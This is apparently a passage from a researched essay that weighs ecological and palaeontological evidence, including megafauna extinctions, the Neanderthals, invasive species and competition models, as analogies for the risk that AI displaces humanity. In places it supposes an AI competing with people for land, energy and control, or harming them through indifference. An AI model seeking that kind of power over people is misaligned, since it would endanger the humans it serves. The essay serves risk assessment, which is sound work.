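A hypothetical species of giant sloth has 100,000 members. When food is plentiful, every 100 sloths produce 8 young a year and 5 die of natural causes, so the population can grow by at most 3% a year. Then people arrive and kill 4 of every 100 sloths each year, so the population shrinks by 1% a year even though the survivors are breeding as fast as they can. About 37,000 sloths are left after a century and about 660 after five centuries. The last one dies after about 1,150 years. During any hunter's 30 years of hunting, the number of sloths falls by only about a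 quarter, so people may not realise the species is dying out.

For every 100 deer in the same valley, 40 young are born each year and 20 deer die of natural causes. If people also kill 4 of every 100 deer a year, the same amount of hunting that wipes out the sloths, the deer population can still grow by 16% a year until it fills the valley again.

The deer also put the sloths in more danger. If people ate only sloths, their numbers would fall as sloths became scarce. Once they killed fewer than 3 of every 100 sloths a year, the sloths would begin to recover. But people who can live on deer, fish and plants do not decline with the sloths, and they keep killing the sloths they meet. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives this varied diet as an important reason why humans caused extinctions when most predators do not.

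How fast a species dies out depends on whether hunters kill fewer animals as it becomes rare. In the example, they kill a fixed share of the sloths. If they prized sloths enough to keep killing 4,000 a year however few remained, the species would disappear in under 50 years. Most real extinctions seem to have been much slower. In South America, sites where people killed or butchered megafauna span about 10,000 years.

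Growth records in the tusks of American mastodons, relatives of the elephant, support this account. They show that mastodons matured earlier in the last thousand years before they died out. Young mammals mature later when they are short of food, so this is what we would expect if hunters were thinning out the herds and leaving more food for the rest. A 2001 computer simulation, which Barnosky considers the most convincing evidence for the effects of hunting, also found that hunters entering North America could have caused many extinctions even if climate played no part. The evidence is weakest in Australia, where archaeologists have found no kill sites so far. People may have done more damage there by burning vegetation than by hunting, though the record from that period is poor.

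### Prey or competitors?

Humans hunted most of these animals, and others lost their habitat or the species they fed on. Few seem to have died out because they competed with humans for the same *niche*, the resources and conditions that a species depends on. This weakens the comparison with AI, since the usual worry is that AI would compete with people for land, energy and control, rather than hunt them for food.

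*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the losses fell mainly on large mammals that competed with humans, directly or indirectly. Direct competition doesn't explain the loss of most of the extinct species. The 46 extinct species on Svenning and colleagues' list of the largest mammals were all plant-eaters, including mammoths, giant sloths and rhinoceroses, and people can't live on grass and leaves. In their review of the extinctions' ecological effects, Tomé and Smith also find that the losses fell disproportionately on large plant-eaters.

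Sabre-toothed cats and dire wolves are better candidates because they hunted some of the same animals as people. If people had left them short of prey, we would expect to see evidence in their teeth, since carnivores chew more bone when meat is scarce. Studies of tooth wear have found no sign of a food shortage as these predators approached extinction.

The case for indirect competition is better. Barnosky estimated the total weight of people and other large animals over time. In the early extinctions, the growing weight of people almost exactly matched the weight of the animals lost, as if people were taking over food that had supported other species. But the combined weight collapsed between about 15,000 and 11,500 years ago, and took about 9,700 years to recover, even with farm animals included. If people had wiped out other animals mainly by taking their food, the number of people should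 have risen as the animals disappeared. The long gap suggests that in the largest wave of extinctions, something killed animals much faster than people replaced them. Hunting could have done this, and so could a temporary fall in plant growth, which Barnosky thinks contributed.

Freitas-Groff considers the objection that predation and over-harvesting might be irrelevant to AI. He replies that both are examples of a species expanding and using its surroundings "without regard to neighboring species". AI could treat people with the same disregard, even if it harmed them in a different way.

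This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a newcomer must be hostile or hungry to be dangerous, but it doesn't justify applying the 50% loss to AI risk. Early humans presumably had as little regard for mice as for mammoths, but under 1% of the smallest mammals died out. Disregard was deadly mainly for animals that people hunted and that bred slowly. Humans breed slowly too, so a small extra death rate could eventually wipe us out, but we can't infer from the analogy whether AI would cause one.

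Today's threats to wildlife more closely resemble what Freitas-Groff describes. Habitat destruction is now the largest cause of extinction, ahead of introduced species and hunting, and a farmer who clears a forest usually isn't trying to harm the animals in it. The modern record may therefore be a better comparison for an indifferent AI, but most of the damage it covers is extinctions that are forecast and have not yet happened.

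### A share of which species?

The other difficulty is deciding which species to include in the total. Modern humans met nearly all land mammal species, so all of those could count as having encountered a more capable newcomer. On that basis, 4.5% died out. Among species of 45 kg and over, 52% did, and among plant-eaters of at least a tonne, including those on islands, 81% did.

Both extremes bias the rate, because choosing large mammals for having died out partly decides the answer in advance, while choosing all mammals averages in thousands of mice, bats and shrews that early humans hardly affected. Matching humans by size would put them in the 45–100 kg group, which lost 32%, since the average person weighs about 67 kg. But size mattered because it made animals slow to breed and worth hunting, and only slow breeding clearly carries over to people facing AI. Freitas-Groff includes Barnosky's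 50% among his possible priors, and how much weight it deserves depends on why we think humans resemble the animals that died out.

The record doesn't support the broader claim that humans have wiped out a large part of all species on Earth. Biologists have described about 2 million species, and mammals make up well under 1% of them, so even losing every mammal would barely change the total. Svenning and colleagues report very limited losses among plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates during the prehistoric extinctions. Steinhardt, relying on a 2011 review, puts losses over the last 500 years at a few percent of all species. The true number is uncertain because some species, especially insects, may have disappeared before anyone described them.

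The claim may come from confusing extinct species with threatened ones. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more as vulnerable or worse. Using the IUCN's 2022 assessments, Freitas-Groff projects that about 16% of all mammal species will die out within a century. Steinhardt reports that if most endangered species died out in the next century and losses continued at that rate, most species would be gone within several centuries. That loss would be on the scale of the five great mass extinctions.

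Extinction counts also leave out declines among the species that survived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) estimates past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal. It finds that 91% of them declined, and that the spread of modern humans explains the pattern better than climate does. The researchers estimate that the total number of large wild animals has fallen by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. A large mammal species that met modern humans had roughly even odds of dying out, and if it survived, its numbers probably fell. For humanity, the closest equivalent to what happened to most of the surviving species would be a population collapse.

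## Did modern humans cause the end of the Neanderthals and other human species?

Modern humans probably contributed to the end of the Neanderthals, although researchers disagree about how. They know much less about why other human species disappeared. Neanderthals and other extinct humans deserve a separate count because they were closer to being our rivals than mammoths or giant sloths were. One reader of Freitas-Groff's survey told him that people facing AI would be in a position more like that of these extinct humans than that of mammoths.

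Neanderthals belong to the *hominins*, the group of modern humans and all extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. Most hominins died out long before modern humans existed, so the count depends heavily on which species we include.

### When the two groups met

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans evolved in Africa, and some early groups that left it interbred with Neanderthals more than 200,000 years ago, but lasting contact came much later. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024) analyses the DNA of people who lived in Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago. It estimates that the two groups overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years. The German genomes contain Neanderthal DNA from a single episode of interbreeding, between about 45,000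 and 49,000 years ago, which left traces in all non-Africans studied so far.

Neanderthals and modern humans did not necessarily live near each other, even when both were in Europe. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) obtained DNA from 27 of the last Neanderthals in Belgium and France (*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*). Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, while some of these Neanderthals were still alive. But the dates of bone tools from Belgium suggest that modern humans settled there only after the Neanderthals had gone.

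The timing makes a coincidence unlikely. Neanderthals had survived for nearly 400,000 years, then disappeared within about 7,000 years of modern humans' arrival. If a species faces the same risk every year and lasts 400,000 years on average, it has less than a 2% chance of dying out in any given 7,000-year period. But a change in climate could have both weakened the Neanderthals and opened Europe to newcomers, so this doesn't imply a 98% chance that modern humans were responsible.

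### Competition

*Competitive exclusion* is the ecological principle that two species limited by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely if one uses it better. If modern humans displaced the Neanderthals this way, the two groups should have needed much the same food and territory, and the Neanderthals should have lost ground even where the climate still suited them. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined dated archaeological sites with simulations of past climates to estimate where each group could live. They reported that the two groups used similar niches, and that in southwestern Europe the Neanderthals retreated south during a mild period, as modern humans spread.

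*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) used a computer model to compare competition and climate as causes. The model simulated Neanderthals and modern humans as they migrated, interbred and competed for food while the climate changed rapidly. It produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at using scarce food. Abrupt climate changes were not a major cause overall, though they mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe.

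However, Timmermann chose the size of that advantage himself, so his result is not evidence that modern humans had it. Archaeologists have looked for it without much success. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed claims that modern humans had advantages such as better weapons and hunting methods. They concluded that the remains the two groups left are too similar to explain why one disappeared.

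Modern humans could still have had a decisive advantage that was too small for archaeologists to notice. In the population model in *Living on the edge* (2019), a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children wipes out the Neanderthals within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% does so in about 10,000 years. Researchers have the remains of only a few hundred Neanderthals, far too few to reveal such a small difference.

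The zoologist Clive Finlayson objects in Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?* that competition is the "default argument". He says researchers fail to find evidence for a volcanic eruption or a change in climate, then blame modern humans without showing what they did. He is right that much of the case for competition rests on ruling out other causes. But the timing and the similar niches are also evidence for competition, even if nobody has identified the advantage modern humans had.

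### Violence and disease

If modern humans killed the Neanderthals directly, archaeologists should find wounds and massacre sites where the groups met. If modern humans brought diseases to which Neanderthals had no immunity, the Neanderthal population should have collapsed soon after contact, as Indigenous populations in the Americas did after 1492.

*Living on the edge* simulates both disease and violence. Neanderthals disappear much faster than they seem to have in reality when disease cuts infant survival by 10%, and they also die out suddenly when violence cuts adult survival by 10%. The researchers add that Neanderthals were so thinly spread that an outbreak or a series of attacks would probably have destroyed local groups without reaching the rest. These results count against a sudden catastrophe across the whole continent, but they don't exclude occasional killings and infections that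 added up over 5,000 years, since the model also implies that a very small extra death rate would have been enough to cause extinction.

Neanderthal remains from Goyet in Belgium provide direct evidence of violence, or at least of cannibalism. Someone butchered the Neanderthals found there. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that those whose DNA they studied were unrelated women, girls and young boys. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that these individuals came from elsewhere. The researchers do not blame modern humans, who may not yet have reached the region.

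### Climate

If climate killed the Neanderthals, conditions around 40,000 years ago should have been worse than those they had already survived. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka* (2024) estimates how much land had a suitable climate at different times. The area shrank gradually after the last warm period before our own, which peaked about 125,000 years ago. But when the Neanderthals disappeared, it was about the same size as at three earlier low points they had survived, around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago.

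The same objection weakens the climate explanation for the loss of large mammals. Climate may still have made the Neanderthals more vulnerable, because their habitat expanded less in the warmer intervals before their extinction than it once had. DNA also suggests that their numbers fell sharply before modern humans arrived.

### Small numbers

A small population can die out without any enemy or disaster. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, tested whether this alone could explain the Neanderthals' end. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so that no extinction in the model could result from inferior abilities. They left modern humans out altogether. Then they examined three dangers:

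- *Inbreeding*: children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene.
- *Allee effects*: birth rates fall in a sparse population, for example because people struggle to find partners.
- *Stochasticity*: a run of bad luck, such as several years with few births or few girls, can finish off a small group.

Inbreeding endangered only populations that started with about 50 people. The lowest published estimate of Neanderthal numbers is 5,000, so inbreeding alone probably did not cause their extinction.

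Allee effects were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

0.33 × *N* ÷ (*N* + *A*)

where *N* is the size of the population and *A* is the strength of the Allee effect. If *A* is zero, a third of women give birth each year, so each has a child about every three years. The researchers ran ten simulations of 10,000 years for each setting. Populations that started with 1,000 people died out every time once *A* reached 301. At that point the share is 0.33 × 1,000 ÷ 1,301, or about 25%, which means a child every four years. The problem then feeds on itself, because when the population has fallen to 500, the gap between births is nearly five years.

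Average gaps among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so four years is normal. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that Allee effects may have been enough to cause the extinction. The model shows how strong the effect would need to have been, but nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals or modern humans, so we don't know whether it was that strong.

Small population size also does little to explain why the Neanderthals died out when they did, since genetic estimates suggest that their population had been small for most of their history. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can last a very long time before chance events wipe it out. They also suggest that modern humans hastened the extinction just by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them from one another. In that case, modern humans would have contributed to the extinction without being smarter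 or better armed.

The evidence on inbreeding varies by region. Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia had closely related parents, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) interprets unusual bones from a Spanish cave as evidence that inbreeding played a role in the extinction. But the best-preserved genome from Goyet, about 45,000 years old, shows no sign of recent inbreeding. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no significant increase in harmful mutations between earlier and later Neanderthals. Their results count against a slow genetic decline as the main cause, but Allee effects and bad luck would not necessarily leave such a trace in DNA.

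### Absorption

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by having children with modern humans until nobody was recognisably Neanderthal. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculated how long this would take. In their model, modern humans join a Neanderthal tribe at regular intervals and replace a fixed share *x* of its members each time. Neither group's genes give any advantage. After *j* arrivals, the Neanderthal share of the tribe's genes is

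(1 − *x*)ʲ

If newcomers replace 5% of the tribe once a century, the Neanderthal share falls to 95% after the first arrival, to about half after 14 centuries and to 0.5% after 103. By then, 99% of the tribe have inherited the modern human version of any given gene from both parents. The researchers find that the change could take 10,000 to 30,000 years if newcomers replace between 0.8% and 8% of the tribe each time.

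If the Neanderthals disappeared through interbreeding with modern humans, many of the last ones should have had recent modern human ancestors. Researchers have DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none had recent modern human ancestry. If one late Neanderthal in five had such ancestry, a random sample of 16 would include none of them only about 3% of the time. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous ten generations.

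Amadei and colleagues reply that the sample isn't random. Tribes that absorbed many newcomers would no longer look Neanderthal, so the individuals we recognise as Neanderthals would come from groups that newcomers never joined. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test with Neanderthal DNA. Absorption in the model also takes longer than the roughly 5,000 years for which the groups are known to have overlapped in Europe, so Amadei and colleagues include earlier contact elsewhere. Absorption probably contributed only a little to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Children of mixed couples may have grown up mostly among modern humans, which would have left the Neanderthals with even fewer children of their own.

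### What researchers believe

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to score possible causes of the Neanderthals' disappearance from 0 to 6. Demographic causes, such as small numbers and inbreeding, averaged 3.41. Environmental causes, including climate and epidemics, averaged 3.08, and competition with modern humans averaged 2.40. Population size scored highest of any single cause, at 4.44. Respondents rated the social advantages of modern humans (3.19) well above their cognitive advantages (2.19), so few seem to think that Neanderthals disappeared because they were less intelligent.

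Opinions varied more about competition and the environment than about demography, and 30% of respondents answered "don't know" about epidemics. Two people wrote in absorption, which the questionnaire did not list. Inbreeding scored 3.12, but the questionnaire predates the newest genetic evidence against it.

Forecasters need to know whether Neanderthals would have died out when they did if modern humans had stayed in Africa, but the survey did not include this question. A researcher could name small population size as the main cause and still think that Neanderthals would have survived longer if modern humans had not taken territory or isolated the remaining groups. The timing suggests that they would have. Most plausibly, modern humans slightly increased the losses of a population that was already too small to withstand them.

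### Other human species

Modern humans also interbred with the Denisovans, an Asian group that scientists know mostly from DNA. Nobody knows exactly when or why the Denisovans disappeared, or how far modern humans absorbed them.

*Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. It disappears from the record about 50,000 years ago, roughly when modern humans were spreading through the region, but there is no direct evidence that the two species met. Another small island species, *Homo luzonensis* of the Philippines, left too few remains to establish when it died out.

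*Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years. Its last known remains come from Java and are a little over 100,000 years old, so it probably died out before modern humans reached the island. Earlier hominins, such as *Australopithecus* and *Homo habilis*, died out more than a million years before our species existed, so modern humans cannot have caused their extinctions, though our ancestors may have contributed.

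Raia and colleagues attribute much of this record to climate in *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (2020). They matched fossil sites with simulations of past climates and found that *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and an older species called *Homo heidelbergensis* each lost a large part of their suitable climate just before they disappeared. They think competition with modern humans probably made the Neanderthals' situation worse.

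*Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (Van Holstein and Foley, 2024) looked for the effects of competition among hominins. If competition often caused extinctions, hominin species should have died out more often when more of them were alive. The study found no such pattern across hominins as a whole, and the reverse within the genus *Homo*. Competition seems to have affected how often new species formed, while climate may have mattered more for extinction.

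The two studies therefore disagree less than their subjects might suggest. Neither gives much support to the idea that hominins regularly wiped each other out. But counting species is a poor test of what happens when one unusually capable species arrives, because a hominin species could be safer alongside four others of similar ability than alongside a single species that is much more capable.

### One in 18, or every one?

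In the comments on his report, Freitas-Groff estimated how many human species modern humans had wiped out. He did not count absorption, because he wanted cases in which a population stopped reproducing rather than merged with another. He considered the evidence about *Homo floresiensis* weak. That left the Neanderthals as one possible case among about 18 species of *Homo*, or 6%. He thought this figure was too uncertain to use as a separate class. But it was close to his averages for other animals, so he gave the species comparison more weight.

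Another forum user, commenting on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. The user wrote that our lineage had "out-competed, displaced, and extinguished" every other large-brained social ape since its split from chimpanzees, and expected the same to happen to humans if AI became able to compete with us.

Both counts include species that never met modern humans. Most of Freitas-Groff's 18 died out too early, so they are not evidence that a species could survive such a meeting. The commenter treats the same early extinctions as victories for our lineage, without evidence that our ancestors caused them. Some of those early species may have been our ancestors. Whichever hominin survived longest would have outlived all the others, whatever killed them, so our survival alone doesn't show that our lineage caused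 their extinctions.

A better count includes only species that modern humans met. Interbreeding proves that they met Neanderthals and Denisovans, and they may also have met *Homo floresiensis*. In the table below, an extinction counts as caused by modern humans only if the evidence makes that likely.

| Species included | What counts as a loss | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| About 18 species of *Homo* | Possibly wiped out by modern humans, not absorbed | 1 of 18 |
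| Neanderthals and Denisovans | Disappeared for any reason | 2 of 2 |
| Neanderthals and Denisovans | Modern humans probably helped to wipe them out | 1 of 2 |
| Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* | Disappeared for any reason | 3 of 3 |
| Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* | Modern humans probably helped to wipe them out | 1 of 3 |

The recount raises the rate from 6% to somewhere between a third and 100%, but it is based on only two or three cases. Even if each of two species had only a 50% chance of disappearing, both would disappear a quarter of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because they involve the same newcomer during the same ice age.

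Excluding absorption is reasonable if the outcome of interest is that people die out and leave no descendants. Someone more concerned about a group losing its separate existence would count absorption as a loss. Because Neanderthals and modern humans had fertile children together, some researchers regard them as two populations of one species. On that view, one human population replaced another, and the table contains even fewer encounters between species.

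### Long lifespans and sudden rivals

The same fossils can also support a very low estimate of extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the fact that modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years to limit the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the yearly risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

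*e*^(−*μt*)

With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%. If we start from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would give the same 10% chance.

The researchers also checked these limits against the lifespans of other hominin species. The median species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. A species with an even chance of surviving 970,000 years has a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. That is higher than the risk for most mammals but consistent with the limits.

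This approach also partly answers the worry that survivors will always look back on a past without extinction, however high the risk was. Our long history is some evidence against a very high natural risk, because most of the few who survived such a risk and went on to study it would have developed science unusually early, before their luck ran out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that in their simplest model, allowing for this kind of luck changes the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The change would be much larger if science could not have developed any earlier than it did, which they consider implausible.

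A species with a low natural risk of extinction can still face a high risk once a rival arrives. A Neanderthal statistician living 47,000 years ago, when her species had already lasted about 383,000 years, could have used the same method and the 10% threshold to calculate that the yearly risk of extinction was probably below 1 in 166,000. The chance of extinction over the next 7,000 years would then have been at most about 4%. Her estimate would have fairly reflected the dangers Neanderthals had faced until then, but it would not have covered modern humans, who were about to settle in Europe.

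She could include them by splitting the risk into two parts:

yearly risk = risk without a rival + (chance that a rival arrives that year × chance that its arrival ends the species)

Suppose a more capable rival arrives once in a million years on average and wipes out the existing species half the time. This adds only 1 in 2 million to the average yearly risk of extinction, so a typical species could still last hundreds of thousands of years, but the chance of extinction is 50% once a rival has arrived.

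Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise limit their result to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and they warn against dismissing new ones, including artificial general intelligence. They also say our own lineage probably drove some hominins to extinction. As far as we know, modern humans have never met a more capable species, so we can't infer from our 200,000 years of survival how likely we would be to survive meeting one.

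## How often does a more capable newcomer wipe out an established species?

Most species that arrive in a new place don't wipe out any others. The extinctions newcomers do cause have happened mainly on islands, and mostly because the newcomer ate the native species rather than outcompeting it. We can't estimate how often newcomers cause extinctions from the large mammals and the Neanderthals, because both met the same newcomer, modern humans.

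### Choosing the example by its outcome

People pick humans as the example of a capable newcomer partly because humans caused so many extinctions. Choosing cases by their outcome this way can make almost anything look dangerous. Suppose 200 capable species have spread into new territory and four wiped out a rival. Someone who studies only those four will conclude that capable newcomers always cause extinctions, when the true rate is 2%. A fair displacement class therefore has to include capable newcomers that wiped out nobody.

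*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses an argument, like Bostrom's about gorillas, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so intelligence may not be the best explanation of human power. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", though he still takes the danger seriously. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

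A defender of the comparison could reply that intelligence gives a species control only above some threshold, perhaps the ability to build on what earlier generations learned, and that chimpanzees fall below it, so their failure to dominate mice is weak evidence against the comparison. This is plausible, but it leaves humans as the only newcomer above the threshold, and we can't tell from one case how dangerous such newcomers usually are. Freitas-Groff tries to allow for this by lowering some of his rates, such as by dividing by the number of ape species.

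### When competition ends in extinction

Competitive exclusion, which some researchers blame for the end of the Neanderthals, gives a theoretical reason to expect capable newcomers to cause extinctions. The standard model comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on it separately in the 1920s. It describes how the number of residents, *N*₁, and the number of newcomers, *N*₂, change over time:

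d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × [1 − (*N*₁ + *αN*₂) ÷ *K*₁]

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × [1 − (*N*₂ + *βN*₁) ÷ *K*₂]

Each *r* is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room, and each *K* is how many of its members the habitat could support without the other species. *α* measures how much one newcomer holds back the residents, compared with one extra resident. It is 1 if a newcomer uses up as much of what the residents need as another resident would, and 0 if newcomers don't affect the residents. *β* measures the effect of residents on newcomers in the same way. A species grows while its square bracket is positive and shrinks while the bracket is negative.

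In an invented forest, the nuts can feed 1,000 resident squirrels. A new squirrel species arrives that wastes less of each nut, so the forest could feed 1,100 newcomers. Both species eat only these nuts, and *α* and *β* are both 1. Once there are about 1,100 newcomers, the residents' bracket is 1 − 1,100 ÷ 1,000, or −0.1. It stays negative however few residents are left, so the newcomers' 10% advantage is enough to wipe the residents out.

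Now suppose each species gets half its food from something the other doesn't eat, so *α* and *β* are both 0.5. The populations settle at 600 residents and 800 newcomers, because 600 + 0.5 × 800 = 1,000 and 800 + 0.5 × 600 = 1,100. The residents lose 40% of their numbers but survive. If they became rarer, each would have more food, and they would recover.

In general, the residents survive if *α* × *K*₂ is less than *K*₁. With half the food in common, the newcomers could eliminate the residents only if the forest could feed more than 2,000 newcomers, twice its capacity for residents. If it could feed 100 times as many newcomers as residents, they could eliminate the residents with an *α* just above 0.01. Arguments about AI usually assume a far larger advantage than ecologists observe between competing species, so we can't assume people would be safe just because they and AI need mostly different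 things.

Natural communities contain many more species than a simple reading of the exclusion principle would allow. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called one case "the paradox of the plankton", because dozens of species of drifting algae live in the same water and need the same few nutrients. Competitors often use different foods, or the same food in different places or seasons. Predators may also eat more of whichever competitor is most common and so stop it from taking over.

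Exclusion can also be too slow to finish. If the resident squirrel population in the first example can grow by at most 10% a year, it never shrinks by more than about 1% a year and takes roughly 700 years to die out. In that time, a new disease or a run of cold winters could easily reverse the newcomers' small advantage.

### The record of introduced species

People have carried thousands of species to new places, and the results are a better test than human history because they include newcomers that did little harm. Clout (2010) points out in *Invaders on the Wing* that many of these species never establish themselves or spread far.

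The largest survey of introduced species that have established themselves somewhere is an assessment for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 37,000 such species. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of them. At least 218 have caused local extinctions, in which a native species disappears from an area but may survive elsewhere. Researchers have recorded 1,215 of these extinctions.

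By that count, about one established newcomer in 170 has caused even a local extinction. The share of encounters that ended in extinction must be smaller, because each newcomer met many native species. If each met only ten, there were 370,000 encounters, and about 0.3% ended in a recorded local extinction. The true figures are higher, since nobody has studied the effects of most introduced species, and some arrived too recently to have had their full effect.

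The same assessment found that introduced species contributed to 60% of the recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16%. The 60% figure is much more alarming than the earlier result, but the two are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Similarly, most house fires may start in kitchens even though very few kitchens catch fire. For a forecast about AI, we need the chance that an arrival leads to an extinction, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

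The low rate is also an imperfect answer, because most of the 37,000 introduced species are plants and invertebrates, and there is no reason to think they were more capable than the species they met. But even among introduced vertebrates, only 14% have caused documented harm of any kind.

Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, implicate 30 species of introduced mammal in 58% of all modern extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. In an article for The Conversation, *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, the researchers identify the worst as cats, which contributed to 63 extinctions, and five species of rodent, which contributed to 75. The 30 species also include hedgehogs and brushtail possums.

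### Islands and continents

Islands account for about 90% of the documented global extinctions in which introduced species were a major cause. The brown tree snake wiped out the Guam flycatcher, which lived only on Guam, and eliminated or severely reduced many of the island's other birds. Islands like Hawaii and New Zealand had no native mammals that hunted on the ground, so many of their birds had no defence against rats or cats. Island species also have small ranges and nowhere else to go.

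*Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared 220 islands. Bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found only on those islands. However, the share of surviving bird species now under threat did not depend on the number of predator species. Blackburn and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable species had already disappeared. If so, the danger from a newcomer is greatest soon after it arrives.

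Predators rarely arrived on islands without people, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to extinctions. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that bird extinctions peaked around the year 1300 at about 80 times the normal rate, as people first settled Hawaii, New Zealand and other Pacific islands. The settlers brought rats, pigs and dogs. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* finds that human settlement also made every group of native animals it studied more likely to disappear. Hunting or clearing forests for farms may therefore have caused some of the losses that appear to be due to rats.

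Introduced predators threaten comparatively few species on most continents, but Australia is the main exception. In *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026) count at least 40 mammal species lost since 1788, out of about 340, and blame most of the losses on cats and foxes. They list other or unknown causes for nine of the 40. If cats and foxes caused the other 31 extinctions, they wiped out about 9% of the country's mammal species in less than 240 years.

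Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, had argued that experts blame these predators on the basis of opinion rather than data. They compared the last confirmed record of each lost population with the estimated date when the predators arrived. For 44% of the losses that experts blamed on foxes, and 20% of those blamed on cats, they could not confirm that the predator arrived before the population disappeared. They also found no sign that threatened mammals were scarcer where cats were more common.

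Woinarski and colleagues reply that the last record of a species is a poor guide to when it died out, because scientists seldom visited the desert and animals could survive there unseen for decades. In their own analysis of the same data, species were last recorded an average of 41 years after cats arrived. They also note that attempts to return native mammals to their old habitats tend to succeed where managers remove cats and foxes or fence them out, and to fail elsewhere. These results are better evidence than the dates because they show what happens when the predators are absent. Cats and foxes probably caused many of the extinctions, but Wallach and Lundgren have a fair point about worldwide totals like the 58%, which also depend heavily on expert judgement about what killed each species.

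### Predators kill more species than competitors do

Competition is one of the most common ways introduced species harm native ones, but it has rarely driven a species to extinction. It accounts for 24% of the documented harms in the IPBES assessment, compared with 18% for predation. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* counts 152 bird species and subspecies that have died out since 1500 at least partly because of introduced species. Predation contributed to 117 of these extinctions, habitat damage to 31, disease to 29, and competition to only six.

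The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines described a similar contrast on islands in 2008. Introduced predators have wiped out many animals there, but competition from introduced plants has wiped out few native plants, even though a typical oceanic island now has about as many introduced plant species as native ones. Sax and Gaines also suggested that some native plants may already be doomed but take a very long time to disappear. That would fit the squirrel example, in which exclusion took centuries even when the two species needed exactly the same food.

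The equations also suggest why competitors are less deadly than predators. As residents become rare, they compete less with one another, and each survivor gets a larger share of any food the newcomers can't use. Pressure from a predator doesn't ease in this way if it has other prey. Human hunters, for example, could live on deer while they killed the last giant sloths.

This is some reason to doubt the usual form of the displacement argument, in which AI outcompetes people for land and energy. But the most common harm in the IPBES assessment, at 27%, is change to the surroundings, such as the soil or water, rather than predation or competition. Such changes have contributed to about five times as many bird extinctions as competition has, and an AI that altered the environment for its own purposes would harm people in the same way.

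### Replacements in the fossil record

The fossil record covers the long periods that competition might take to wipe out a species. It contains many cases in which one group of animals declined while a similar group flourished, and palaeontologists often assumed that the successful group had driven out the other.

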